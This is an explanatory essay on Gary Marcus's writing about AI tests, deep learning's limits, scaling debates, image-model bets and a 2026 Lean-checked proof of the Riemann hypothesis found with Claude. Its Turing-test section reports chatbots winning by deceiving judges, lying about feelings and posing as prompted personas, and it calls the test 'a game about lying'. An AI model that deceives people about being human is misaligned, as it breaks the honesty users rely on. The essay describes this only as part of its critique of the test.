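# Gary Marcus's Scientific American essays on artificial general intelligence and the limits of language models

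## Gary Marcus and his 2017 essay on replacing the Turing test

Gary Marcus is an American cognitive scientist, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, and a prominent critic of the methods behind current artificial intelligence (AI). His early research, including a 1992 monograph, dealt with how children learn language. He later founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber acquired, and in early 2017 he was director of Uber AI Labs. Project Syndicate's profile *Gary Marcus* also names him as founder of Robust.AI, a robotics company, and co-author of *Rebooting AI* with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. His criticism of neural networks predates all these ventures. In *Not on the Best Path*, he told Hoffmann that he found in 1998 that the small networks of the day handled new cases that resembled their training examples but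 failed on cases that did not.

Scientific American lists three essays by Gary Marcus. *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* appeared in March 2017. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think* appeared on June 6, 2022, and *AI Platforms like ChatGPT Are Easy to Use but Also Potentially Dangerous* followed in December 2022.

A neural network is a program that learns its behavior from examples. Training adjusts a large set of numbers until the network's outputs are correct. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers to find patterns in large amounts of data. A large language model (LLM), such as GPT-3 or the models behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on text to predict what comes next. Symbolic AI is an older approach in which a program applies explicit rules to explicit symbols, as databases, logic systems and proof checkers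 do. Marcus's 2022 essay uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI with the flexibility and resourcefulness of human intelligence. Other people use different standards, which is part of why they disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

### The case against the Turing test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game" in which a machine tries to convince a judge, through conversation, that it is human. Marcus (2017), in *Am I Human?*, the print version of the first essay, objected that a machine has to deceive the judge to win, for example by lying when asked whether it has feelings.

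Marcus's example was Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that fooled about a third of its judges in 2014 by posing as a sarcastic 13-year-old boy from Odessa. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it how many legs a camel has. Goostman replied "Something between 2 and 4. Maybe, three?" and changed the subject to Aaronson's job. Each judge had only a few minutes, and Marcus thought a longer interview would have exposed the program.

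Much stronger systems have since passed the Turing test. Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen had interrogators chat with a person and a machine at the same time and then pick the human. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73 percent of the time when a prompt told the model what sort of character to play, and 36 percent of the time without the prompt. Jones calls the test "a game about lying" for the models.

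When the results first circulated, Marcus focused on the prompt in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*. It told the model to play a young, introverted person who uses slang, a persona similar to Goostman's. He overstated his case by adding that ELIZA, a keyword-matching chatbot from the 1960s, beat ChatGPT when the model had no such instructions. ELIZA scored 23 percent, which beat the 21 percent of an older model, GPT-4o, but did not beat GPT-4.5. Unlike Goostman, GPT-4.5 did not depend on canned evasions. The result is better evidence of conversational skill than the 2014 one, though Marcus's complaint about what the game rewards still stands.

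Marcus proposed a set of tests instead, arguing that no single test can measure intelligence, just as no single event measures athletic ability. In January 2015, he and the AI researchers Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso gathered about 50 colleagues in Austin, Texas, to plan a competition with several events. Marcus, Rossi and Veloso (2016) called it the Turing Championships in *Beyond the Turing Test*. In a sidebar to the 2017 essay, the journalist John Pavlus described four candidate tests and how well machines did on each. The scores below are from Pavlus.

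| Test | Task | Standing in March 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | Decide what an ambiguous pronoun refers to | Best system 58% on 60 questions; pass mark 90% |
| Standardized testing | Sit the science exams that schoolchildren take | Aristo, from the Allen Institute for AI, averaged 75% on unseen fourth-grade multiple-choice questions without diagrams |
| Physically embodied Turing test | Build things from parts, with and without instructions, then explain the work | "Science-fictional" |
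| I-Athlon | Complete a battery of automatically scored tasks, such as translating speech or narrating a video | Fair prospects in translation and image understanding; narrating a video still science fiction |

### How the Winograd schemas fell

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, devised the first of these tests as a direct replacement for Turing's. His best-known item is the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," followed by the question of what is too large. The answer is the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes it the suitcase, although the grammar is the same. Readers can tell which is meant because they know that an object doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small.

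The pairing keeps a program from passing with a simple trick. A program that always chooses the nearest noun will get one half of the pair right and the other half wrong. Since the examiners pick a half at random, that program can expect to score 50 percent, the same as guessing. Levesque also ruled out sentences that a program could solve by word association. "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast" is unsuitable because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

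The 60 questions in the 2016 contest were ordinary pronoun problems, not Winograd schemas as Pavlus's account has it. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz explain in the organizers' report, *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, that these problems came mostly from published fiction and nonfiction and served as a qualifying round. Nobody qualified, so the round of true schemas never took place. The 58 percent score came after the organizers fixed unexpected punctuation in the input files that had caused problems for some entries. The best score before the fix was 48 percent.

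Marcus wrote in the essay that combining language with knowledge of this kind "remains far out of reach for machines." Less than three years later, machines were doing well on a standard set of 273 schema sentences. One system reached 72.5 percent in May 2019, and another reached 90.1 percent that November. The successful systems were language models that had first learned from huge collections of text. Researchers then trained many of them further on pronoun problems similar to those in the test.

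*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis, Marcus and two colleagues, 2022) concedes that the challenge has been defeated but denies that this demonstrates common sense. It cites an earlier team's finding that 37 of the 273 sentences can be solved by simple word association. If a tree crashes through a roof and "it" needs repairing, for example, a model can choose "roof" because the word is associated with "repaired." When another team, led by Yanai Elazar, tightened the scoring and the training conditions, the models' performance dropped significantly. The paper also argues that success even on a perfect set of schemas would not establish common sense, because a model trained for the task may use its knowledge of sizes and containers only to resolve pronouns. Models that choose the right answer also often cannot pick out the right explanation for it.

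This account is persuasive for the 2019 systems but weaker for later ones. Kocijan and his co-authors acknowledge that Elazar's team studied models with task-specific training, so the analysis does not cover models that solve schemas without it. They also admit that they were wrong to assume that, because people use common sense to resolve pronouns, a machine would have to do so too.

### Science exams and robot builders

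Language models also raised Aristo's scores on science exams. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute, told Pavlus that no program could get above 60 percent on an eighth-grade science test. In 2019 his colleague Peter Clark and the Aristo team reported more than 90 percent on the eighth-grade New York exam and more than 83 percent on the twelfth-grade one, again on multiple-choice questions without diagrams.

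Davis had already explained why such scores might mislead. Examiners write school tests to separate strong pupils from weak ones, so they leave out what every pupil knows. His alternative included questions such as whether a cow that died yesterday will be alive tomorrow, and whether you can fold a watermelon. An exam without such questions can miss the gaps in knowledge that distinguish a machine from a child.

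Robots have managed parts of the construction test. In 2018 engineers at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore had two robot arms assemble the frame of an IKEA chair in about 20 minutes, but people had programmed the order of the steps. In 2025 a project called Manual2Skill came closer to the original idea. It used a model that handles both images and text to turn the pictures in a furniture manual into a plan, which a robot then carried out. Neither project ran the full test. Charles Ortiz of the speech-technology company Nuance, who proposed it, also wanted robots to improvise with toy blocks and explain what they had built.

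### Following a film

Pavlus's four events do not include the one Marcus cares about most, although the essay mentions it. In 2014 Marcus proposed a "comprehension challenge," in which a program would watch any television show or online video and answer questions about it, such as why a character considered having someone killed.

*Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool* (Paritosh and Marcus, 2016) describes a way to write the questions. Three people play a game about, say, a film. The "reader" and the judge have seen it and the "guesser" has not. In each round either the reader or the guesser poses a question, both answer it, and the judge tries to tell from the unsigned answers who has seen the film. All the answers then go on a shared board, so the guesser gradually learns the story. When the judge can no longer do better than chance, the questions asked so far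 cover roughly what a viewer would know, and they become the test for machines.

According to Marcus, nobody has built the full test, which he estimated would cost $25 million to $50 million. Its questions would need constant updating because reviews and plot summaries appear online within hours of a broadcast. He offered to bet that no system of the time would come close to human performance.

Researchers have since built similar but smaller tests, and the results so far favor his side of the bet. In *SF20K Competition 2025* (2026), the best system correctly answered 65.7 percent of story questions about short films, against 91.7 percent for people. The gap is wider in *Video-MME-v2* (2026), where Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 49.4 and people scored 90.7. That test scores related questions as a group, so scattered correct answers earn less. Sound matters a good deal, since in *Evaluating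 Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash scored 39.3 percent from 256 still frames and 61.1 percent from the whole film with its soundtrack.

*LF-VideoQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) came closest to the original proposal. It used 94 films from 2023 or later, to reduce the chance that models had been trained on them, and more than 6,300 questions about what characters know and believe. One question is how Logan's trust in Wade changes during *Deadpool & Wolverine*. A full answer has to connect a promise at minute 35, an admission at minute 61 and a refusal at minute 112. Even models given the screenplay missed many of the points needed for a complete answer, and the best model without it recovered barely half as many as they did. But an LLM wrote the questions, and the team tested only open-source models.

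All these scores come from models older than the strongest ones of late 2026. The gap may already be narrower, because models passed the earlier tests quickly.

### What passing a test shows

Machines twice passed a test that had looked out of reach, and critics answered each time that the test had been weak. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) regard this pattern as dogma, because a hypothesis that is revised after every machine success can never be proved wrong. They prefer to weigh a series of increasingly hard achievements, as people do when judging one another, and conclude that current systems have general intelligence.

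The charge has some force against the Winograd designers, who did expect a winning system to have common sense. But researchers had raised the objection to their test before machines beat it. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without addressing the problem of understanding. A year later Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether solving the schemas would, on its own, convince them that a system was intelligent. Anyone proposing a test ought to answer that question before the results come in. If the answer is no, neither a high score nor a low one can settle whether a system is intelligent. Marcus has partly answered it. He told Hoffmann that he would be "genuinely impressed" by a machine that could follow new films as an audience does, which is weaker than saying he would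 conclude that it understood them.

A system that passes the test should also pass when the test changes but the required knowledge stays the same. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the facts about what fits into what are the same for a trophy in a sentence, a video of someone packing and a robot loading boxes. A system that has grasped those facts should manage in all three settings. If it has only learned patterns specific to the test, it should do well on the sentences and badly elsewhere. Either result would be evidence against one side, which the argument has mostly lacked.

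In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that matching behavior is not enough, since quite different processes can produce the same behavior. They cite a comparison in which LLMs and people often agreed about which news sources were reliable, but the models stayed confident on weak evidence where people withheld judgment. But that is also a difference in behavior, and researchers found it by choosing harder cases. If a long search found no such cases, it would be hard to say what the hidden difference in process was.

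## The June 2022 essay: why Marcus held that AGI was not imminent

In May 2022 DeepMind, an AI company owned by Alphabet, presented Gato, a single neural network that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Around the same time Tristan Greene, a columnist at The Next Web, wrote that human-level AI would not arrive in our lifetimes. Nando de Freitas, the DeepMind researcher who had overseen Gato, replied that "the game is over." Al-Sibai, in *Google Says It’s Closing in on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, quotes him as adding that solving the challenges of scaling "is what will deliver AGI." Scaling means improving a model by giving it more data, more computation and more parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Marcus responded to de Freitas in his second Scientific American essay, published on June 6, writing that the game was far from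 over.

### What Gato could do

One network can do such different jobs if all of them take the same form. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) converted words, patches of images, button presses and robot movements into sequences of numbered tokens. Gato learned to predict the next token, much as a language model does. Most of its training data recorded the behavior of programs that were each expert at one task, so Gato was learning to imitate them.

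Gato was trained on 604 tasks. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist's score, it scored above 50 on more than 450 of them, but the specialists usually stayed ahead. On a set of 45 simulated robot-arm tasks, Gato passed 80 percent of the specialist's score on 35 but 90 percent on only three. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a similar network trained on Atari alone did so on 44. In one exception, Gato stacked blocks of unfamiliar shapes with a real robot arm about as well as an earlier system built for that job. Marcus's remark that Gato rarely worked as well as other contemporary systems is fair.

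Gato's performance on tasks it had not trained on is a better guide to general intelligence. The DeepMind team held four tasks out of the original training, then trained a smaller version of the network on a limited number of demonstrations of each. Its broad earlier training helped it swing up a pole and do an assembly task. In a foraging game, earlier training only on similar games worked just as well as the broad training. In Atari boxing, a network with no earlier training did best.

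### The three flaws

Marcus accepted that AI was making progress in areas such as speech recognition and realistic images. But in the text now on Scientific American's website, he complained that the field was stuck on two old problems: making AI reliable and getting it to handle unusual circumstances. He blamed three flaws in deep learning. The patterns it learns are superficial, its results are hard to interpret, and other processes such as memory and reasoning cannot easily use them.

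Marcus's argument depends mainly on the claim that networks learn superficial patterns. A network that has learned what stop signs usually look like, but not what they are for, will do well as long as new scenes resemble its training pictures. It has no other knowledge to use when it meets an outlier, a case unlike those in its training. A person would reason from what they know about stop signs, but a network's output is not in a form that a reasoning program can readily use. And if engineers cannot interpret the results, they will struggle to find the fault before it causes harm.

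The essay supports this with single examples, but Marcus had offered more systematic evidence in *Deep Learning* (2018). It described a program that had mastered the Atari game Breakout but failed when researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the paddle. Marcus also cited Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who inserted distracting sentences into passages that question-answering models had to read. Average accuracy across sixteen models fell from 75 percent to 36 percent. Both tests changed a detail that would hardly trouble a person, so they are good evidence that those systems had learned something shallower than the task seemed to require.

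Marcus thought the field was making the problem worse by settling into a "local minimum." The term comes from neural network training, which reduces errors through small adjustments. Training can get stuck where every small adjustment increases the errors, even though a much better solution exists further away. He argued that companies were similarly making small gains on benchmarks with tools they poorly understood, when they needed basic research into systems that can learn and reason at the same time.

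### Captions, cubes and a stop sign

Marcus began with Gato's captions for a photograph of a baseball pitcher. One was correct, another described a man throwing a ball at a pitcher, and the third added a batter and a catcher who were not in the picture. He called these the system's "top three guesses," but they were the first three captions that Reed and colleagues drew at random from the model, without picking the best. They still show that Gato often produced false captions, but not that it ranked them highly.

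His image examples concern compositionality, the way the meaning of a whole depends on its parts and their arrangement. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, confused a red cube on top of a blue cube with a blue cube on top of a red one. Google's Imagen, asked for a horse riding an astronaut, drew astronauts riding horses. Both cases involved familiar words and only a few objects, so the difficulty lay in what was on top of what.

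Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, had looked for such failures more methodically. They wrote 14 captions aimed at suspected weaknesses and generated ten images for each. Five captions produced at least one entirely correct image, but none produced ten. When asked for a donkey and an octopus holding the two ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it, the system drew all the participants but never got more than one of the relationships right, and no octopus had eight legs. It correctly drew a maple tree without leaves in New England in January, but it never drew an old man's parents as older than he was.

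Whether that is a good result depends on what the system is for. An artist can keep the best of ten pictures, but a system that people trust with their safety has to be right nearly every time. Marcus and colleagues made this distinction and called the images stunning. Their sample was small and deliberately hard, so it shows that DALL-E 2 had trouble with relationships but not how often ordinary users would notice the problem. Later image models handle such captions much better, and Marcus concedes this about GPT-4o in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*.

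The Tesla example has higher stakes. A car on Autopilot drove toward a worker who was carrying a stop sign in the road, and it slowed only when the driver intervened. Marcus argued that the system could recognize people and stop signs in their usual places, but could not handle the two together. This explanation fits his theory well, but he inferred it from a single incident, and a camera or braking fault could have looked the same from outside.

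Marcus cited GPT-3's trouble with basic arithmetic and a sentence it wrote claiming that some experts believe eating a sock helps the brain return from an altered state. This fluent nonsense illustrates his point that a model can learn how people write about experts without learning what is true.

### The network that could not copy odd numbers

Marcus's argument goes back to small networks he tested in 1998. He trained them to return binary numbers unchanged, using only even numbers as examples. He told Hoffmann that the networks could then copy some even numbers they had not seen before but systematically failed on odd ones.

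Marcus gives a four-digit version of the task in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind*.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1010 (ten) | 1010 |
| Training | 0100 (four) | 0100 |
| Training | 1110 (fourteen) | 1110 |
| Training | 0000 (zero) | 0000 |
| Test | 1111 (fifteen) | People answer 1111; some networks answer 1110 |

Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last digit is 0 throughout the training. To see why that matters, suppose that the network has one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with a layer of other units in between. After each example, training adjusts every connection by this rule:

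change in connection = learning rate × error signal at the receiving unit × activity of the sending unit

The last input unit is always 0 during training, so the product that determines changes to its connections is also zero, and they keep their random starting values. The correct value for the last output unit is 0 in every example, so training pushes that unit toward 0 whatever the other digits are. Practice on the first three digits does not help, because the last output unit has its own incoming connections. Given 1111, the network copies the first three digits and ends with a 0.

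That answer is consistent with the training data, because "copy the number" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" both fit all four examples. *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) makes the same point with ordinary numbers. If 2 goes with 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8, people expect 7 to go with 7. A rule that copies even numbers and subtracts one from odd numbers fits just as well, but it gives 6. So the network fails by generalizing differently from people. A conventional computer program avoids this because its programmer writes the rule as f(x) = x, where x can stand for any number. This is what Marcus means by manipulating symbols, and it is why he favors hybrid systems, which combine a neural network with symbolic AI.

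The experiment does not show that neural networks cannot follow rules, and Marcus rejects that reading in the chapter. A network with a single input unit that holds the whole number as a quantity, joined to a single output unit by a connection of strength 1, copies odd numbers perfectly. The failure arises when a network with a separate unit for each digit has to learn the rule from limited examples. GPT-3 and Gato also have a different design, the transformer, which uses the same connection strengths at every position in a sequence, so what it learns about a digit in one place can carry over to another. The 1998 result clearly illustrates the kind of failure Marcus expected, but it could not establish that the systems of 2022 would fail in the same way.

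### Demonstrations and money

Marcus also thought the public was getting a distorted picture of AI. The biggest AI research teams had moved from universities to companies, which he accused of "publication by press release" in place of peer review. He borrowed the software industry's word "demoware" for products that look good in a demonstration but may not work well enough in the real world.

Some of his own examples count against the charge. OpenAI's researchers discussed the cube problem in their paper on DALL-E 2, and Google's researchers produced the pictures of astronauts on horses. The Gato paper eventually went through peer review. His complaint about access is stronger. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus recounts that OpenAI promised him and Davis access to GPT-3 in 2020 and never followed up, so they had to test it through an acquaintance's account. They ran only 14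 captions on DALL-E 2 because they were relying on Aaronson's access and did not want to impose. OpenAI had also released no details of DALL-E 2's training data, so outsiders could not tell which captions were new to it.

At the end of the essay, Marcus noted that companies had shown off driverless cars, automated radiologists and all-purpose digital assistants without delivering them. He expected investment to dry up in a "winter of deflated expectations" if the industry failed to solve the problems of unreliability and outliers. Continued investment would therefore refute his forecast only if those problems remained unsolved.

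### From "light-years" to "decades"

The essay's best-known forecast exists in two versions. In the text Scientific American first published on June 6, Marcus wrote that human-level AI was still "light-years away." The opening also mentioned that Elon Musk would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. The current online version reads "likely decades away" and omits Musk. The rewording may date from the October 2022 print version, titled "Artificial Confidence."

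The change makes Marcus's record easier to check, because the later phrase, "likely decades", is a forecast rather than a figure of speech like "light-years", which gives no date. On a natural reading, it puts AGI in the 2040s or later. This is also bolder than doubting Musk's date of 2029, since AGI in 2032 would be consistent with that doubt but would prove the forecast wrong.

### The case for scale

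De Freitas's slogan had a serious argument behind it. Reed and colleagues compared three sizes of Gato and found that larger models performed better after the same amount of training. They had limited the largest to about 1.2 billion parameters so that it could control a robot in real time. On this view, Gato performed worse than specialized systems because it was small, and faster hardware would allow bigger models. Reed and colleagues also noted that general methods that use computing power well have tended to overtake specialized ones eventually.

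But that comparison measured performance on tasks Gato had trained on, while Marcus was concerned with cases outside the training. In block stacking, a more relevant test, larger models needed fewer demonstrations to adapt to new shapes. This result is encouraging for the scaling argument, although new shapes are only a small departure from the training.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, based his case on language models. In *My Bet*, Alexander (2022) gave a recent version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed when Marcus tested it. GPT-3 got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He also tried similar questions, in case OpenAI had taught the model Marcus's examples. Marcus replied that Alexander had retested only the old failures, so he could not have noticed any answers that had become worse. Davis then ran the full set of questions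 that he and Marcus had earlier put to GPT-3, and found a smaller improvement, with some answers worse than before.

In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander argued more broadly that the failures of small models reveal little about large ones. He put GPT-2 at about 1 billion parameters, GPT-3 at about 100 billion and the human brain at 100 trillion, though he called the brain figure an irresponsible guess. By these figures, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and could reason a little, and GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and did noticeably better. He saw no reason to conclude from this that progress would stop short of human level.

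Alexander also questioned whether people have a separate ability to model the world that networks lack. A five-year-old he tested on Marcus's questions scored 73 percent, against 63 percent for GPT-3, and nobody would say that she was missing a part of her brain. He suggested that simple pattern-matching may become reasoning as brains grow and learn. He noted that human ancestors had only about five million years after the split from chimpanzees, which is enough time to evolve a larger brain but probably not a new kind of brain. Alexander was close to 50-50 on whether this was right, but he objected to Marcus's confidence that it was wrong.

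In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus answered that he had offered the failures as evidence, not proof. He pointed to BIG-bench, a collection of tests with 442 authors, which had shown that some abilities improved with scale and others did not. He put the chance that AGI would need a paradigm shift at 90 percent and the chance that it would need symbols at 80 percent. By his reading, Alexander's figures were 60 and 34 percent. He also promised to admit his mistake on YouTube if a much bigger but otherwise unchanged GPT could follow whole novels and films and answer subtle questions about the characters.

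Alexander was right that fixing one example after another should lower confidence that a fundamental barrier exists, but Marcus was also right that old examples are a poor test once they are public. Neither had data on how often each new model failed on fresh questions of the same kind and difficulty, which would have helped most.

### Can a network learn to use symbols?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, also doubted that scale was enough, but he was skeptical of Marcus's remedy. In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, Browning and LeCun agreed that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, as people do in algebra, but disputed that engineers have to build the ability in. People may have invented symbols to communicate and coordinate, and then learned to use them in their heads. If so, a network could learn to use them too.

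Skeptics of hybrid systems also had a technical objection. Training makes small adjustments to a network, but strict symbolic rules cannot change gradually, so the usual method cannot improve a symbolic module along with the rest of the network. Forcing all reasoning through such a module could create a bottleneck. Researchers had been building hybrids since the 1980s, often with worse results than neural networks alone. Critics had also declared deep learning stuck several times before, and each time it had overcome the supposed barrier.

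Marcus's best evidence for a built-in ability comes from infants. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of invented "sentences" with a fixed pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li." The infants then heard new syllables, and they looked longer toward the speaker when the pattern changed, for example from "wo fe wo" to "wo fe fe." They had apparently learned a pattern that applied to syllables they had not heard earlier in the experiment. Seven-month-olds could have learned this ability since birth, but Marcus also cites later work suggesting that newborns can do something similar.

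In his Noema reply, *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus called LeCun's acceptance of symbol manipulation a "monumental concession." The two agreed on that point, but it left open whether a network could acquire the ability by training. Later evidence has strengthened the case that it can. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly in ways that researchers once took as some of the strongest evidence for symbols in the mind. However, those networks first train on vast amounts of text, while the infants needed two minutes of syllables, so the two may have acquired the ability differently.

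## What has happened since to the claims of the June 2022 essay

### Image models and Scott Alexander's bet

The best-known test of Marcus's claim about compositionality was a bet that did not involve him. In June 2022 Alexander bet Vitor, a reader of his blog, $100 that image models would learn to follow prompts of this kind within three years. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* sets out the terms. The bet used five scenes, including an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick and a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. The best model available on June 1, 2025 would draw each scene ten times, and Alexander would win if, for at least three scenes, at least one picture was right in every detail.

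DALL-E 2 drew none of the five scenes correctly. Alexander declared victory that September with pictures from Imagen, but professional data labelers accepted only one scene. DALL-E 3 got two scenes right in January 2024, although forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) had put the chance of a win in 2023 at 90 percent. On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o drew all five correctly on the first attempt. The agreed judge, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, ruled for Alexander, who told the story in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

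Marcus conceded the bet but thought it was stupid, because a company can train a model on any prompt that has been public for three years. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. Alexander had found one himself with a prompt for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a basketball, reading a newspaper and carrying a raven with a key in its mouth. Alexander compared the model to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected the problem to go away when models could draw in stages and check their work.

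Some of the old failures no longer occur. In April 2026, ChatGPT Images 2.0 drew a horse riding an astronaut who was riding a pelican on a bicycle (Willison 2026). Others lasted longer. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) reports that ChatGPT finally drew a violin without a bridge, but still drew a coffee cup with many holes as full of coffee.

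Larger sets of prompts give a better idea of how often models fail. GenEval 2 breaks each prompt into separate details, which an automated judge then checks. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back to Move Forward*, report that Google's Nano Banana 2 scored 97.0 on objects, 83.7 on positions and 76.4 on counts. Its overall score is 63.4 because the benchmark uses a geometric mean, in which one wrong detail sharply lowers the score for the whole prompt. This is a milder form of the weakness that Marcus saw in 2022. A system that checks each picture and then edits it, much as Alexander suggested, reached 84.3 with a different image model. It chose its final picture using the benchmark's own scoring method, which may have inflated its score.

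*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests image models on 801 deliberately difficult prompts. One is for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another is for a compass whose needle points toward the setting sun. The best model, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement in 23.9 percent of the tasks. Many people would also struggle to draw the dice, though not the compass. Given these results, Marcus's prediction for 2027 looks likely to hold, but exposing the weakness now takes much harder prompts than a red cube on a blue one.

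### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 2022 Marcus could cite GPT-3's trouble with basic arithmetic. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's large language model.

The Riemann Hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it with an estimate that gives each whole number x a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, and adds up the chances for every number up to n. The hypothesis implies that the true count of primes differs from this total by no more than about √n, apart from logarithmic factors. Mathematicians had known since 1896 that the estimate's percentage error shrinks toward zero as n grows,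 but they could not rule out deviations much larger than √n.

Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled and that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted. They also ran the proof through several independent checkers, because bugs in Lean had previously let through proofs that 0 = 1. Two of the checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, assuming that set theory is sound.

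*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a letter in which Alpöge described who did what. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, number systems built from polynomials. One proof, by Stepanov, depends on multiplicity, or counting the same root several times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simpler problem, and he found the setting in which they might work. This led the pair to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. A chain of them could imitate multiplicity, and Claude suggested making the chain √X steps long for a sum of length X. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line."

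### Marcus's reply

Two days later, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but said that many people had misread it and that it did not mean AGI had arrived. In his view, an exceptional mathematician had driven the work, and current AI could not have done it alone. He wrote that it had also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of formalized mathematics that hundreds of people or more had built over years, and that fields such as medicine have nothing similar.

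He is right about the guidance. Anthropic says that when it had earlier asked Claude to tackle the Riemann Hypothesis, Claude produced a lesser result and no proof. But other results needed far less help. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a *Quanta* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of work with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. The person typing the prompt doesn't have to be an expert either. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old without advanced training in mathematics, solved the problem with one prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro.

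A single prompt can still draw on human ideas. After OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged in a statement reported by Scientific American that the company had sent its prompt after hearing about work he was doing with Alpöge. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told reporters that the pair's work had not influenced the proof, though Scientific American noted that the proof's method was similar. The number of prompts is therefore a poor measure of how much a model did by itself, although 377 results are too many to attribute to one brilliant collaborator.

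Marcus also argued that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the process. But no human had proved the hypothesis in 167 years, so a system could need expert help with it and still match human intelligence. His stronger reason is that success in mathematics is weak evidence of ability in other fields.

Marcus's complaint that the proof was "hardly elegant" at 250,000 pages was soon out of date. By November 25 there was a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) links to a check of it. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers, but its 265-page draft still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. Marcus had heard of no new techniques in the proof. Alpöge's letter describes some, but other mathematicians will have to judge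 how new they are, and Aaronson expects them to need years to digest the argument.

The proof relies on mathlib for its foundations, but most of its code is new. Mathlib holds over two million lines, and the proof is roughly eight times as long. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks the proof probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written.

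Marcus compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, which led to little outside chess. The comparison is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general language model, and only Lean and mathlib are specialized. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, expects the methods to work for anything that has a definite test, including making better AI. Marcus had predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. Both men think progress will be fastest where a computer can check the answer, but they disagree about how much important work is like that.

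### Does a proof checker make a hybrid?

Lean is plainly symbolic AI, so a language model joined to it fits Marcus's description of a hybrid system. The combination solves the problem he has complained about for years, which is that language models write plausible but false steps. No referee could find all of them in 250,000 pages, but Lean rejects any step that breaks the rules. Aaronson observed that mathematicians had retracted several AI results that came without Lean certificates and none that came with them.

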